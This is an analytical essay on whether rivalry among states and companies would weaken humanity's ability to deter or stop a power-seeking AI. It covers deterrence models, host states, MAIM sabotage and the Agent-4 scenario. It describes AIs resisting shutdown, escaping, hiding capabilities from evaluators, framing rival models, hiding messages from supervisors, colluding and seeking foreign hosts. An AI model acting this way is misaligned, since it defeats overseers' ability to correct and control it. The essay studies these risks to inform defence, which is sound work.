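# Divided human opposition and the risk of states siding with a rising AI

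## How human opposition could restrain an AI, and why it depends on coordination

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable one would attempt a takeover, in which one AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control over what humans can collectively do. An AI that openly gathered power would probably meet resistance, and it might hold back if it could foresee that. How far the prospect of resistance restrains an AI depends on the people who could stop it, and they are often at odds. States compete for military and economic advantage, companies for customers, and political factions for office, and any of them might find a use for an AI that the others want to shut down.

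### Why an AI might seek power

An AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Money, computing power, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, and an AI cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off. Philosophers call these convergent instrumental goals because they are useful means to very different final aims.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the idea using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome, and a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. At each point, the agent can still bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney treats power as the size of that set. To represent ignorance about an AI's goals, Tarsney draws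 the utility function at random and proves that, on several ways of comparing the sets, the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

Many pairs of positions, though, cannot be ranked this way. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect will mainly want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor will want better odds of the few good ones. The result is strongest where an agent could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that this prospect would tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. If even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking it carries great risks, we may not be able to predict much about what an AI will do from the usefulness of power.

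Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power would be useful to an AI, this is weak evidence that the AI would pursue it. Money would help most people achieve many of their goals, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because most people also care about others, fairness and the law. An argument that AIs would take over has to show that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this. If that is right, dangerous AIs may be rarer than many researchers fear. That still leaves the question of what would restrain an AI that had weak scruples or none.

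### The cost of open power-seeking

Provoked opposition, the resistance an actor brings on itself by visibly gaining power, is an old idea in the study of international relations. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that too much power in one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others", a line that *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) treats as a leading statement of the view. Stephen Walt, also a political scientist, refined this view by arguing that states respond to threat, which depends on a rival's total power, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. Nearness matters little for software that can run on any suitable computer, but the other three factors apply fairly easily to an AI.

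People who notice an AI gathering power could cut off the machines it runs on, retrain it, or fight it with cyberattacks or bombs. The AI would have reason to avoid retraining, since the retrained system might no longer pursue its present goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls successful efforts of this kind "correction" and stresses that their difficulty varies greatly. A laboratory that sees its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut the system down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be far harder to remove. More generally, Carlsmith argues that whether an AI succeeds in seeking power depends both on its capabilities and on the constraints and opposition it meets. The same system might therefore fail against one set of opponents and succeed against another.

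The expected cost of this opposition acts as a deterrent so far as it makes an AI hold back. Put as an inequality, the AI holds back if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* < *R*

Here *p* is the AI's own estimate of the chance that its best attempt at power would succeed. *S* is the value of success by the AI's own goals, less whatever it dislikes about the steps to get there. *F* is the value of trying and failing, which might mean shutdown or retraining. *R* is the value the AI expects from restraint, which means continuing to work within the limits humans set. Words such as "expects" and "dislikes" are shorthand for how a system predicts and ranks outcomes when it selects a plan, and they imply nothing about feelings.

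The inequality condenses a framework that Carlsmith introduced in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and later developed further. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Liking her job raises the value of staying honest, her distaste for lying and stealing lowers the value of success, and the prospect of arrest lowers the value of failure.

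If *S* is greater than *R*, and *R* is greater than *F*, the AI holds back as long as *p* is below (*R* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). With invented values of 100 for success, 60 for restraint and 0 for failure, the threshold is 0.6. If the AI expects governments and companies to act together and puts its chances at 0.3, an attempt is worth 30 and restraint is the better choice. If it expects them to quarrel and therefore puts its chances at 0.7, an attempt is worth 70 and the deterrent fails, even though the AI's goals and the means of stopping it are the same. Human division matters mainly because it raises *p*, but it could also make failure less bad for the AI. If a friendly government offered it a refuge worth 40 after a failed attempt, the threshold would fall to one third.

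Because *p* is the AI's estimate, a coalition that would form against the AI deters it only if the AI expects that coalition. At very high values of *p* the deterrent disappears, since the consequences of failure barely affect the AI's calculation. Carlsmith observes that the traditional argument for AI takeover assumed this case, with a system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and by many routes. Opposition can deter only an AI that has a real chance of both winning and losing. Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI with unknown goals would be to gamble in those conditions, and says this would be the most interesting calculation to have.

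An AI that expected humans to shut it down however it behaved would have little to lose by trying to seize power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this danger as a security dilemma in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that they may shut it down, and both may have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. The threat of opposition therefore restrains an AI best when the AI can reliably avoid that opposition by behaving well.

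An AI may also avoid opposition by hiding its capability. In the formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), humans decide whether to keep an AI running after seeing how capable it appears. The AI gains *V* if they continue and nothing if they stop. Hiding its capability reduces its payoff by *ζ* and fails with probability *η*. If humans would stop an AI that openly showed high capability, hiding is worth (1 − *η*)*V* − *ζ*, so the AI does better by hiding when *ζ* is small and hiding usually works. Capable AIs with good intentions have the same reason to hide in this model, so the evaluation cannot reveal which ones are misaligned. Such concealment is a realistic possibility, since Rendall and colleagues report that today's most advanced systems often recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

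### Who would have to act

The means of stopping an AI are spread across many groups. The company that developed the system is likely to see trouble first, and it can shut down, retrain or withdraw from customers any copies it controls, but not others. The owners of data centres can deny an AI the machines it runs on. These owners are often different firms from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of the chips and data centres they use to train and run their AI systems from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

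Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei can refuse to supply more hardware, which limits an AI's growth but does not affect chips already installed. Network operators can isolate a data centre or block the connections an AI uses to copy itself and communicate, and banks can freeze the accounts it uses. Governments can order all of these businesses to act and can seize equipment if they refuse. Abroad, though, a government has to rely on persuasion, sanctions, sabotage or war. Rivalry between states also complicates the supply of chips, since a large share of the most advanced ones comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China.

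The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It estimated that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total and Chinese companies just over 5%.

Such concentration should make coordination easier, because a few companies and one government could switch off most of the world's capacity. But an AI does not need most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's quarter of the world's capacity is equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work, so even a 5% share would be roughly a million. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the leading developers together probably used less than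 half. A copy of an AI that had escaped its developer would therefore have many other places to run, and a single large owner willing to keep it running could undo much of the effect of the others' shutdown.

### How states may respond to a rising power

Political scientists' terms for how states respond to a rising power also apply when that power is an AI. Balancing means arming or allying with others against the most threatening actor, as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did against Germany in the Second World War. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening actor. Walt defined it as "alignment with the source of danger", and so mainly as giving in. Schweller thinks this is too narrow, because states also join the stronger side for profit. Italy declared war on France in 1940, when France was close to defeat, and in Schweller's account it mainly wanted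 a share of the spoils rather than safety from Germany. A government that felt no threat from an AI might likewise side with it for what it could offer.

Buck-passing means leaving others to resist a threat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, used the idea to explain alliances in Europe before the two world wars. The Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Germany may be an example, since it left Britain and France to face Hitler. Schweller points out that the pact could equally be called bandwagoning to divert an attack, and that in such cases buck-passing and bandwagoning are almost impossible to tell apart. Scholars still dispute whether threatened states more often balance or bandwagon.

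A host state is one that knowingly gives a misaligned or suspect AI computing power, legal protection or territory. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario from Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted the offer would be a host state.

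Shielding means keeping a suspect AI running, or protecting it from others' attempts to restrict it, without necessarily being its ally. A defence ministry might shield its best model if it suspected the model was misaligned but feared that a rival would overtake it during a shutdown. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

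### Rivalry among humans and rivalry among AIs

Here "multipolarity" means that power is divided among rival human actors. Writers on AI often use "multipolar" to describe a world with many powerful AIs, but either condition could exist without the other. For example, human rivals could quarrel over a single AI.

Rivalry among AIs might help humans, because each misaligned system would have to contend with the others, but Carlsmith warns against relying on it. No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. People could likewise lose control to many AIs even if none was supreme. The AIs might also cooperate against humans, or go rogue separately, one after another. In one of Carlsmith's examples, people ask one company's leading model to help stop a rogue model at another company, and the model they asked for help then goes rogue independently.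 This is less likely if the companies train their models in notably different ways, because the models are then less likely to share a flaw.

There are four views of how rivalry among humans would affect the deterrent. The first is that an AI's bid for power would threaten every state and faction at once, so they would put their quarrels aside to stop it. The second is that some states would shelter the AI or ally with it, out of fear or for gain. The third is that each side would protect its own AI, without wanting it to gain power, because restricting it would mean falling behind a rival. The fourth is that parties, companies and movements within a society might have their own reasons to back an AI against their domestic opponents.

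## The view that a bid for power by an AI would unite its rivals

People who hold this view expect old quarrels to matter less once an AI threatens everyone. The United States and China may distrust each other, but both governments would lose their power if an AI ran the world for its own ends. The case draws on theories about how states treat any rising power and on what an AI would lose by attempting a takeover. Some writers even argue that rivalry strengthens the deterrent, because an AI would have to deceive or defeat several independent powers instead of one.

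### Balancing against a threat

Waltz gave the classic account of balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each must protect itself. A state strong enough to defeat all the others could do as it liked with them, including the ones that had helped it. Weaker states therefore do better to join the weaker coalition, where they are safer and their partners need them more. The theory requires only that states want to survive, so it might hold even for governments that are otherwise enemies and do not trust one another.

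Walt's version, in which states respond to threats rather than to power alone, fits AI better. People already rely on capable AI systems without treating them as enemies, just as Belgium lives next to a far stronger France without arming against it. Walt's four sources of threat help explain when people might start to see AI systems as enemies.

A state's total power comes from its population, industry, armed forces and technology, while an AI's would come mainly from its abilities and the number of chips it could run on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the strength of nations to depend on AI abilities and chips too. They point out that if AIs took over AI research and sped it up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. States usually have years to notice that a neighbour is arming, but they might have only months to notice an AI's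 growing power.

Walt argues that states worry most about their neighbours because armies lose strength over distance. An AI that can work through the internet is about as close to Brazil as to California. That removes a common reason for staying out of a conflict, since no country could assume that the danger would stop at someone else's border. But a rising state's neighbours usually have the strongest reason to organise resistance, and an AI might have no equivalent group of countries that are clearly threatened first. Each government would then have more room to wait for another to act.

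The capacity to attack is easier to transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI could steal money online as North Korea does, copy itself to scattered data centres and blackmail its opponents. If it gained control of robots, it might even release biological weapons. They also think attackers have the advantage in biology and in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids. If they are right, governments could not safely rely on their defences and would have good reason to act early, though the same advantage would improve the AI's chances once a fight began.

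Intentions are the hardest of the four factors to judge. Governments infer one another's aims from past conduct, public statements and troop movements, all of which an AI could lack or fake. However, an open attempt at takeover would be easier to recognise than most states' ambitions. A government can persuade itself that a rising neighbour wants only one province, but lasting control over what humans can collectively do would affect every country. Walt's theory therefore predicts strong opposition to an open bid for power and much weaker opposition to an AI that gains influence gradually while appearing friendly.

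Rivals have sometimes acted on such a common interest. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues use this precedent to argue that states would share ways of keeping AI under control, because none of them benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. But a government would give up much more by switching off a valuable AI while a rival kept its own running than by sharing a safety device. States also have a mixed record of balancing against strong states.

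### What a takeover would cost

An AI might also hold back because it could do better by other means. The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024 that probably no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments and institutions by surprise. Barnett expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to trade their labour for property. Barnett thinks genetically engineered people who were cleverer than everyone else would probably do the same rather than try to bring down the government. Humans might even gain from such AIs, since trade creates wealth.

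An AI that tried to seize everything would give everyone who relied on existing laws and markets a reason to oppose it, and that could include other AIs if they owned property. An AI that earned its money lawfully could have the same parties as customers. In an online discussion of Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant connected this argument to a view shared by many social scientists that war usually brings greater losses than trade, provided that both sides are rational, know enough about each other and can negotiate.

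In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war as a failure to reach a bargain to examine when those conditions would hold. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. A war would destroy a share *d* of them, and the winner would take the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 from war. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is then at least as good for both sides as fighting.

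The range of acceptable deals is as wide as *d*, the share that war would destroy. A broad human coalition would lower *p*, the AI's chance of winning, and would probably raise *d*, since the AI would have to fight more opponents in more places. If *p* fell to 0.3 and *d* rose to 0.4, the AI could expect only 0.18 from war, and a fairly modest income from lawful work might be worth more to it.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks there is a significant chance of war, even if both sides act rationally. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 70%, humans put the AI's chances at 30%, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side will demand at least 56% of the resources. The demands add up to 112%, so no deal can satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and scores on benchmarks (standard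 tests of AI ability) are a poor guide to the chance of victory. Humans might also be overconfident if they had always thought of AIs as obedient tools. In a divided world, several governments would make these estimates separately, and an AI might find it hard to tell which of them would fight.

A bargain can also fail because one side expects the other to break it later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. If humans expect an AI to become much stronger, they have reason to attack while they can still win, which worsens the security dilemma between the two sides. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent a shift in power. An off switch raises the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal. Sudden jumps in ability make the problem worse because they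 leave no time to adjust the terms gradually.

A war with an AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries they both recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein fears that such a war would tend to become total. That prospect should make war less attractive, but it would also make a mistake much more damaging.

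The argument from cost becomes weaker as takeover becomes easier. Goldstein restricts the model to AIs with roughly human levels of power, because the costs of conflict shrink as one side becomes vastly stronger, leaving that side less reason to bargain. In the model, an AI with a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of the resources would demand at least 93.1% of them. Peace would still be possible, but humanity would get only 4.9% to 6.9%. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty about very high chances of success. In a more moderate reply to Barnett, Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that a surprise takeover was not so likely on a global scale but thought it plausible enough to guard against.

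The AI also has to want something it can get through trade. An AI with limited needs might be content with a small lawful income, but one that always wanted more resources would have much more to gain from victory. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, which would make peace more valuable to them. Barnett's peaceful route thus depends partly on human choices, because governments that refused such rights would remove one of the AI's reasons for restraint.

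### How rivalry could strengthen the deterrent

If a single government ran the world, an AI that deceived its leaders or disabled its forces would have no other state to worry about. With several rival powers, it would have to fool intelligence services that do not trust one another's reports, and disarm militaries that use different networks and weapons. Rivals also have reasons to watch each other. A Chinese agency spying on an American laboratory might notice something that the laboratory had missed or preferred to ignore, and China would not need American permission to act on it.

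Hendrycks and colleagues base their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on similar reasoning. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation.

The process starts when a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, which the three writers define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals fear that the state could use the AI to disarm or coerce them, or that it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They therefore spy on the project and prepare to sabotage it. The first state knows this, expects its project to fail, and decides not to try.

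Rivals could start with secret sabotage. Hackers or bribed employees might corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or make chips fail more often. Because training can go wrong on its own, the victim might not realise it had been attacked. If secret methods failed, rivals could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, then bomb the site, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary.

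They also doubt that a state could protect itself. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. They say states should make clear in advance which projects they would attack and how, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war, and should build large data centres far from cities. States could also allow inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site is following the rules, so that rivals do not attack a data centre that merely runs chatbots. The proposal also mentions joint off-switches, which would let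 several states halt a project together.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work or that states would dare to attempt it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, have examined the dangers of preventive attacks on AI projects. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) reviews the literature on the debate.

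Rendall and colleagues draw on several of these critics. They think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Bombing might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. Many leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were clearly improving at an explosive rate.

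These doubts are serious because deterrence works only if a rival can see the dangerous project in time, set it back for long enough, and convince the other side that it would accept the risk of retaliation. An improvement in software may be invisible from outside the laboratory, and a copy of the weights stored elsewhere could survive the loss of a data centre. MAIM probably gives states some reason for caution, but it is much less certain than the nuclear retaliation on which its name is modelled.

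This argument applies only partly to an AI that acts for itself. Rivals that fear a loss of control have a motive to watch for misaligned AIs as well as ambitious governments, and the cyberweapons they prepare could be useful against both. A joint off-switch would be more useful still. If the threat of sabotage persuaded states to slow down, developers would also have more time to find and correct misaligned systems.

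But MAIM deters a government by threatening a project that the government wants to finish. Rivals might attack a powerful project because they feared the government that owned it, even if the AI had behaved perfectly, so good behaviour would do little to protect the AI. The government that owned the data centre might also treat the attack as ordinary aggression and defend the system its rival was trying to stop.

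The scheme also works best against a large data centre in a known location, and an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere would offer no such target. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that if even one powerful AI escapes, people may be unable to regain control. Sabotage between states is therefore most likely to help before an AI escapes.

### Turning AIs against one another

Humans may also be able to exploit divisions among AIs. AIs that do not share human goals may not share one another's goals either, so a developer could have one AI watch the others and reward it for reporting a plot. If a takeover needed the help of several AIs, a single informer might expose it. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob cannot coordinate an attack. Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied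 designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together.

A hypothetical example shows the value of this variety. Suppose ten AIs know about a plot and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 89%. If all ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is still 20%. For models that different companies train on similar data with similar methods, the chance may fall somewhere in between.

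AIs that reported a plot might also help defeat it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that members of small human societies often band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. A coalition of humans and AIs could resist a power-seeking AI in much the same way, as long as that AI was weaker than the rest combined and the AIs in the coalition did not turn on their human partners.

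The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent AIs would more probably side with one another than with humans, partly because they would have abilities that humans lack. Two such AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choices and cooperate without communicating. They might be able to inspect each other's code, and so agree to build a successor that would serve both their goals. They could also hide messages in ordinary text through small changes in wording that human supervisors would not notice.

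The essay's main argument does not depend on these abilities. Powerful groups that hate each other have often cooperated to exploit weaker ones, and the essay attributes this to how easily they can communicate. It imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The colonisers are enemies, but they meet often and understand each other well, while the tribe rarely speaks to either. By the time one coloniser has considered the tribe's offer, its rival has found out and offered it a better deal. Humans who tried to recruit one AI against another might be in the same position as the tribe.

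A commenter on the essay replied that AIs which partly share human values would form a coalition around those values, and that misaligned AIs would then form an opposing one. The commenter compared the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The commenter assumes that at least some powerful AIs would be partly aligned. If none were, humans' best hope might be an AI that expected a better deal from them than from the AIs it was conspiring with.

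The colonial story is persuasive for AIs that are far more capable than humans and can talk to one another freely. It is weaker for AIs closer to human ability, which can explain a plot to people and may find one another hard to trust. Any one conspirator could also expose the plot by informing on the others. People would need a way to check the accusation, though, because a misaligned AI might invent a plot to get a rival shut down. Logs of an attempt to copy a model's weights would be much better evidence than the informer's word.

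## The view that some states would shelter or ally with the AI

Governments would unite against an AI only if most of them feared it more than they feared one another, and people who hold this view doubt that they would. A government that is losing ground to a stronger rival may see a misaligned AI as the lesser danger, or as an opportunity that someone else will take if it does not. The AI would then not need to defeat all of humanity, because some humans would be on its side.

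### How the idea developed

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor described several ways a superintelligent AI might protect itself from shutdown. As a backup plan, it might offer to help a foreign government achieve world domination. In return, the government would build a second version of the AI and give it access to all the government's strategic resources. A government that agreed would have little left with which to enforce the AI's promise. Gloor also pointed out that losing the original copy might not matter to an AI as long as another copy with the same goal kept running. Even one foreign host could therefore make a shutdown at home much less of a setback for the AI.

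Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that an AI might not have to be superintelligent to succeed this way. The essay drew on conquests such as Mexico's, where Cortés depended on local allies whom the Spanish later subjugated in breach of their treaties. Kokotajlo suggested picturing humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, but the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who do not. The AI might need only a modest advantage in planning and diplomacy, along with better software for tasks such as analysing military intelligence, and would not need the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, warned that these cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

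In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman described a deal that an escaped AI could offer other states if the United States and its allies were ahead in AI. It could approach isolated countries such as North Korea, or great powers such as China and Russia, and offer technology to help them catch up in exchange for workers and infrastructure for data centres and robots under its control. Shulman thought the same distrust that led great powers to neglect precautions would make those that had fallen behind willing to give up a lot for advanced AI.

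The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, hoped that even China or Russia would not be stupid enough to accept. He found it easier to imagine a government renting servers to an AI posing as a criminal gang, but that government would not count as a host state here, because it would not know it was sheltering an AI. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never elected the officials it was expected to obey, that it did not want to harm humanity, and that another government would accept if this one refused.

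Rendall and colleagues quoted Gloor in October 2026 to explain why people could not simply unplug a superintelligent AI. Their account of the AI race also suggests why some governments might listen to an offer from such an AI. They report that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". They see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if it comes to believe it is in a race. A government that takes the American statements literally may expect to live under American control before long, and it would then have less to lose by dealing with an AI.

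### The Agent-4 scenario

The most detailed account of how states might divide is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down without resistance. In the new scenario, Agent-4 resists, and two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. The new scenario is set in 2027, but its main author thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

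The scenario is more useful as an argument than as evidence, because it shows what each government would have to believe for the coalition against an AI to fail. The writers chose each step, so the number of governments that side with Agent-4 in the story is not evidence of how many really would.

After a leaked memo warns that Agent-4 is misaligned, the American president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other under government supervision. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has hidden the clearest evidence and cast suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House weighs the risk of losing the race to China against the risk that the AI itself would win. It decides it cannot keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4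 down.

Chinese leaders already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world, so they readily suspect that the Americans got rid of Agent-4 because it would not help them do so. China's own leading system, which is secretly cooperating with Agent-4, encourages this suspicion. Most Chinese experts are uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two American systems. These doubts about the American verdict are not enough to make China shelter Agent-4. China stops running the copy it has obtained because it is worried about sabotage and its own system is now nearly as capable.

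Most other governments have no substitute. Agent-4 escapes before the shutdown is complete and appeals to the leaders of several dozen of them. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says the Americans could have superintelligence within a year, and every other country would then become a permanent client state or disappear. It argues that a government that hosts it could watch what it does and switch it off if it stops serving the national interest, while governments that refuse will fall behind those that accept. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it could help them personally.

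This is a wedge strategy, an attempt to prevent or break up a coalition of opponents by making offers or threats to some of them. The United States responds with threats and offers of its own. It threatens to expel any host's diplomats and impose wide trade restrictions. Governments that accept American terms can share 15% of the United States' AI computing power and use a version of Elara-3 far more capable than the public one. They must let American auditors inspect their large data centres for signs of Agent-4, and the United States opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, also get votes on a few of the most important decisions about AI.

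The closest allies quickly accept the American offer, and some other countries take the computing power. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They think the offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which has not guaranteed them access to its later, better models. At first they use Agent-4 cautiously, for low-stakes tasks. Some then bring it into law enforcement, where it reduces crime that it has secretly encouraged. As fear of war grows, many also give it control of weapons.

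The hosts know the United States will still overtake them because it has far more computing power, so they press it to stop developing AI. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner see only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. The three AIs agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with half for the Chinese system, a quarter for Agent-4, and a quarter for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies.

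Governments then sign a public treaty to control AI, and only a few senior Americans know about the private deal behind it. The hosts gain very little. The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes realise too late that Agent-4 and its partner betrayed them. They fall in later decades, and the remaining countries join a US-led world government.

The hosts in this story give Agent-4 enough power to do serious damage, which lets it demand a settlement, but they never give it a good chance of victory. In the inequality set out earlier, this raises *F*, the value of a failed attempt, more than *p*, the chance of success. If success is worth 100 and restraint 60, an AI with a 10% chance of success would attempt a takeover only if it expected a settlement worth about 56 after failing. That is nearly as much as restraint is worth, so an AI with a tolerable life under human rules would probably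 not take the risk. But Agent-4 faces shutdown whatever it does, so restraint is worth almost nothing to it, and even a poor settlement would be an improvement.

### Objections to the scenario

Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found the events a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic. The United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. However, Kokotajlo says similar upheavals happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. This is weak evidence, since players risk nothing by making a dramatic choice, but it suggests the story is not just one writer's invention.

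One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project site thought the scenario overstated both how willing governments would be to give up power and how well they would understand the technical threat. The first complaint is strongest against the later steps. It is easy to believe that a ministry would try out a powerful AI on routine work, but much harder to believe that many governments would let a suspect AI direct their weapons within weeks. The second complaint could make the view more plausible, because a government that did not understand the danger might accept the offer more readily.

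The same reader thought the scenario neglected a likely war over chips, in which a country falling behind might destroy the factories that make them. Such a war would slow the United States and limit how many chips any host could later offer the AI.

Another reader questioned the settlement. Agent-4 and its partner have to convince Elara-3 that they can do enormous harm, but revealing their hidden preparations would help their opponents defend themselves. The reader also wondered why other governments would sign the treaty, since they do not know about the private deal and should be suspicious when the United States suddenly gives up its advantage. These are good reasons to doubt the ending, but they are weaker evidence that no government would have become a host in the first place.

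Two other objections concern the American response. A reader of the original post argued that neither the public nor the government would care enough about a misaligned AI to act as the scenario describes. There might then be no sanctions or counter-offers, but also no shutdown, so Agent-4 would have less reason to seek help abroad. Another reader expected the United States to announce a shutdown but secretly keep Agent-4 as a weapon, which would make the US government the AI's first protector.

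### What each side would bring to the bargain

An AI would do best to start by offering benefits a government could check. It might repair faults in the power grid, for example, or report accurately on the movements of a neighbour's army. Shulman expected offers with "verifiable immediate benefits" to help overcome the lack of trust. Rapid economic growth, or military equality with the United States, would take longer and require more from the host. A design for a better drone would be little use to a country that cannot manufacture drones, so the AI's help would be worth most to a state that had factories and engineers but was short of advanced technology.

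The host's most obvious contribution is computing power. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so few hosts could offer a large share. However, a government could seize foreign-owned data centres on its territory.

Legal protection might matter almost as much. An AI in hiding has to deceive banks, suppliers and landlords, any of whom might report it. With a government's approval it could own companies, hire people and buy electricity openly, and local courts could reject foreign requests to freeze its money. Its machines in the host country would also be beyond the reach of other countries' police.

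Finally, a host could protect the AI with its armed forces. Other states could no longer treat a shutdown as a technical or police matter, because attacking the data centre would mean attacking a country. Three of the hosts named in the scenario (Russia, India and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons. States are wary of attacking a nuclear rival's AI projects, and the same caution might protect these hosts. It would weaken if the AI were openly hostile, so the protection would be strongest while the AI's intentions were still in dispute.

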